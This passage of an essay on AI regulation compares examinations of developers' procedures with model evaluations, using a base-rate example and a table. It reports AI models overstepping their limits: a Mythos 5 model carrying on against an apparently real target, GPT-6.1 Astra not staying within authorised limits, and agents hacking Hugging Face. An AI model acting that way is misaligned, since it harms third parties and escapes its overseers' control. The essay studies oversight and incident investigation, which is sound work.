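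Anthropic's checks on its training exercises had another weakness. Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings that an exercise was faulty, so the exercise stayed in use longer than it should have. An examiner could have a second reviewer check 100 randomly chosen dismissed warnings. If 30 turned out to be valid, the original reviewers would need better rules or more time, regardless of how the finished model performed.

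But a visit to Anthropic that spring might also have been falsely reassuring. In April the company began a major effort to improve security, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and setting strict conditions for their return to their usual work. An examiner would probably have given the managers credit for this. Anthropic later conceded that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

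Knowing about the faulty connection would not have been enough to understand the danger. A regulator that looked only at Anthropic's procedures might have had the connection closed and considered the matter settled. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' aims, but it later withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

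Anthropic says its pre-release checks also gave no sign of misconduct this severe, partly because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Studying the model's behaviour was still essential to understanding the incident.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

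This case is stronger evidence for evaluations than the other two. An examiner could have checked beforehand that OpenAI had scheduled tests, that the results would reach someone with the power to cancel the release, and that this person would not lose a bonus for cancelling it. These checks would not have revealed how the model behaved. A well-run company that skipped the tests might have released the model in good faith.

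The decision is also evidence about governance, because OpenAI gave up a planned release after a bad result. It counts more in the managers' favour if they applied a limit they had set beforehand, because then their procedure worked. If they improvised after a surprising result, they might decide differently about the next model. An examiner could find out which by comparing the date of the limit with the date of the test, but would again need the results to judge whether the limit was strict enough.

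### What an evaluation adds to an examination

A hypothetical example shows how useful an examination could be on its own. Suppose 10% of developers have a serious failure in a year, and an examination that uses no test scores flags 70% of those developers and 30% of the rest. Among 1,000 developers, the examiners would flag 70 of the 100 that have a failure and 270 of the other 900.

A flagged developer therefore has a 70 in 340 chance of a serious failure, or about 21%, compared with 30 in 660, or about 4.5%, for a developer without a flag. The examination has separated the riskier firms from the safer ones without using evaluation results. But nearly four in five flagged developers would have no serious failure that year, so a flag, like a bank's weak management mark, is a better reason for a closer look than for refusing a licence.

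Suppose the regulator adds an evaluation that is as accurate as the examination. How much it helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. In the middle row of the table, the evaluation repeats the examination's result half the time and is independent of it the other half.

| Relationship between the two | Risk if both flag the developer | Risk if neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 38% | 2.0% |
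| Evaluation repeats the examination half the time | 25% | 3.5% |
| Evaluation always repeats the examination | 21% | 4.5% |

In the last row, the evaluation adds nothing, which could happen if both teams worked from the same company reports. If Larkfield gave both teams a report that left out its worst incidents, each might conclude that the firm was safe. The regulator would then treat their opinions as two separate pieces of favourable evidence, although both relied on the same misleading report.

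Even independent investigators may depend heavily on what a company gives them. METR based its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on messages and roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report notes any redaction important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

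The investigators also had no mandate to study OpenAI's management. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. METR's remit did not cover the warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how its staff responded.

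METR also says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this, because it would not depend on being invited.

Later inquiries may rely less on the company's selection of evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic initially lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

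A regulator could go further by giving its two teams different sources. Examiners could interview staff and read the original incident logs. Testers could confirm that they had the version of the model Larkfield planned to release, then test it directly. If Larkfield had given its board a false score, the testers might get a very different one, and the examiners could then find out who had changed it.
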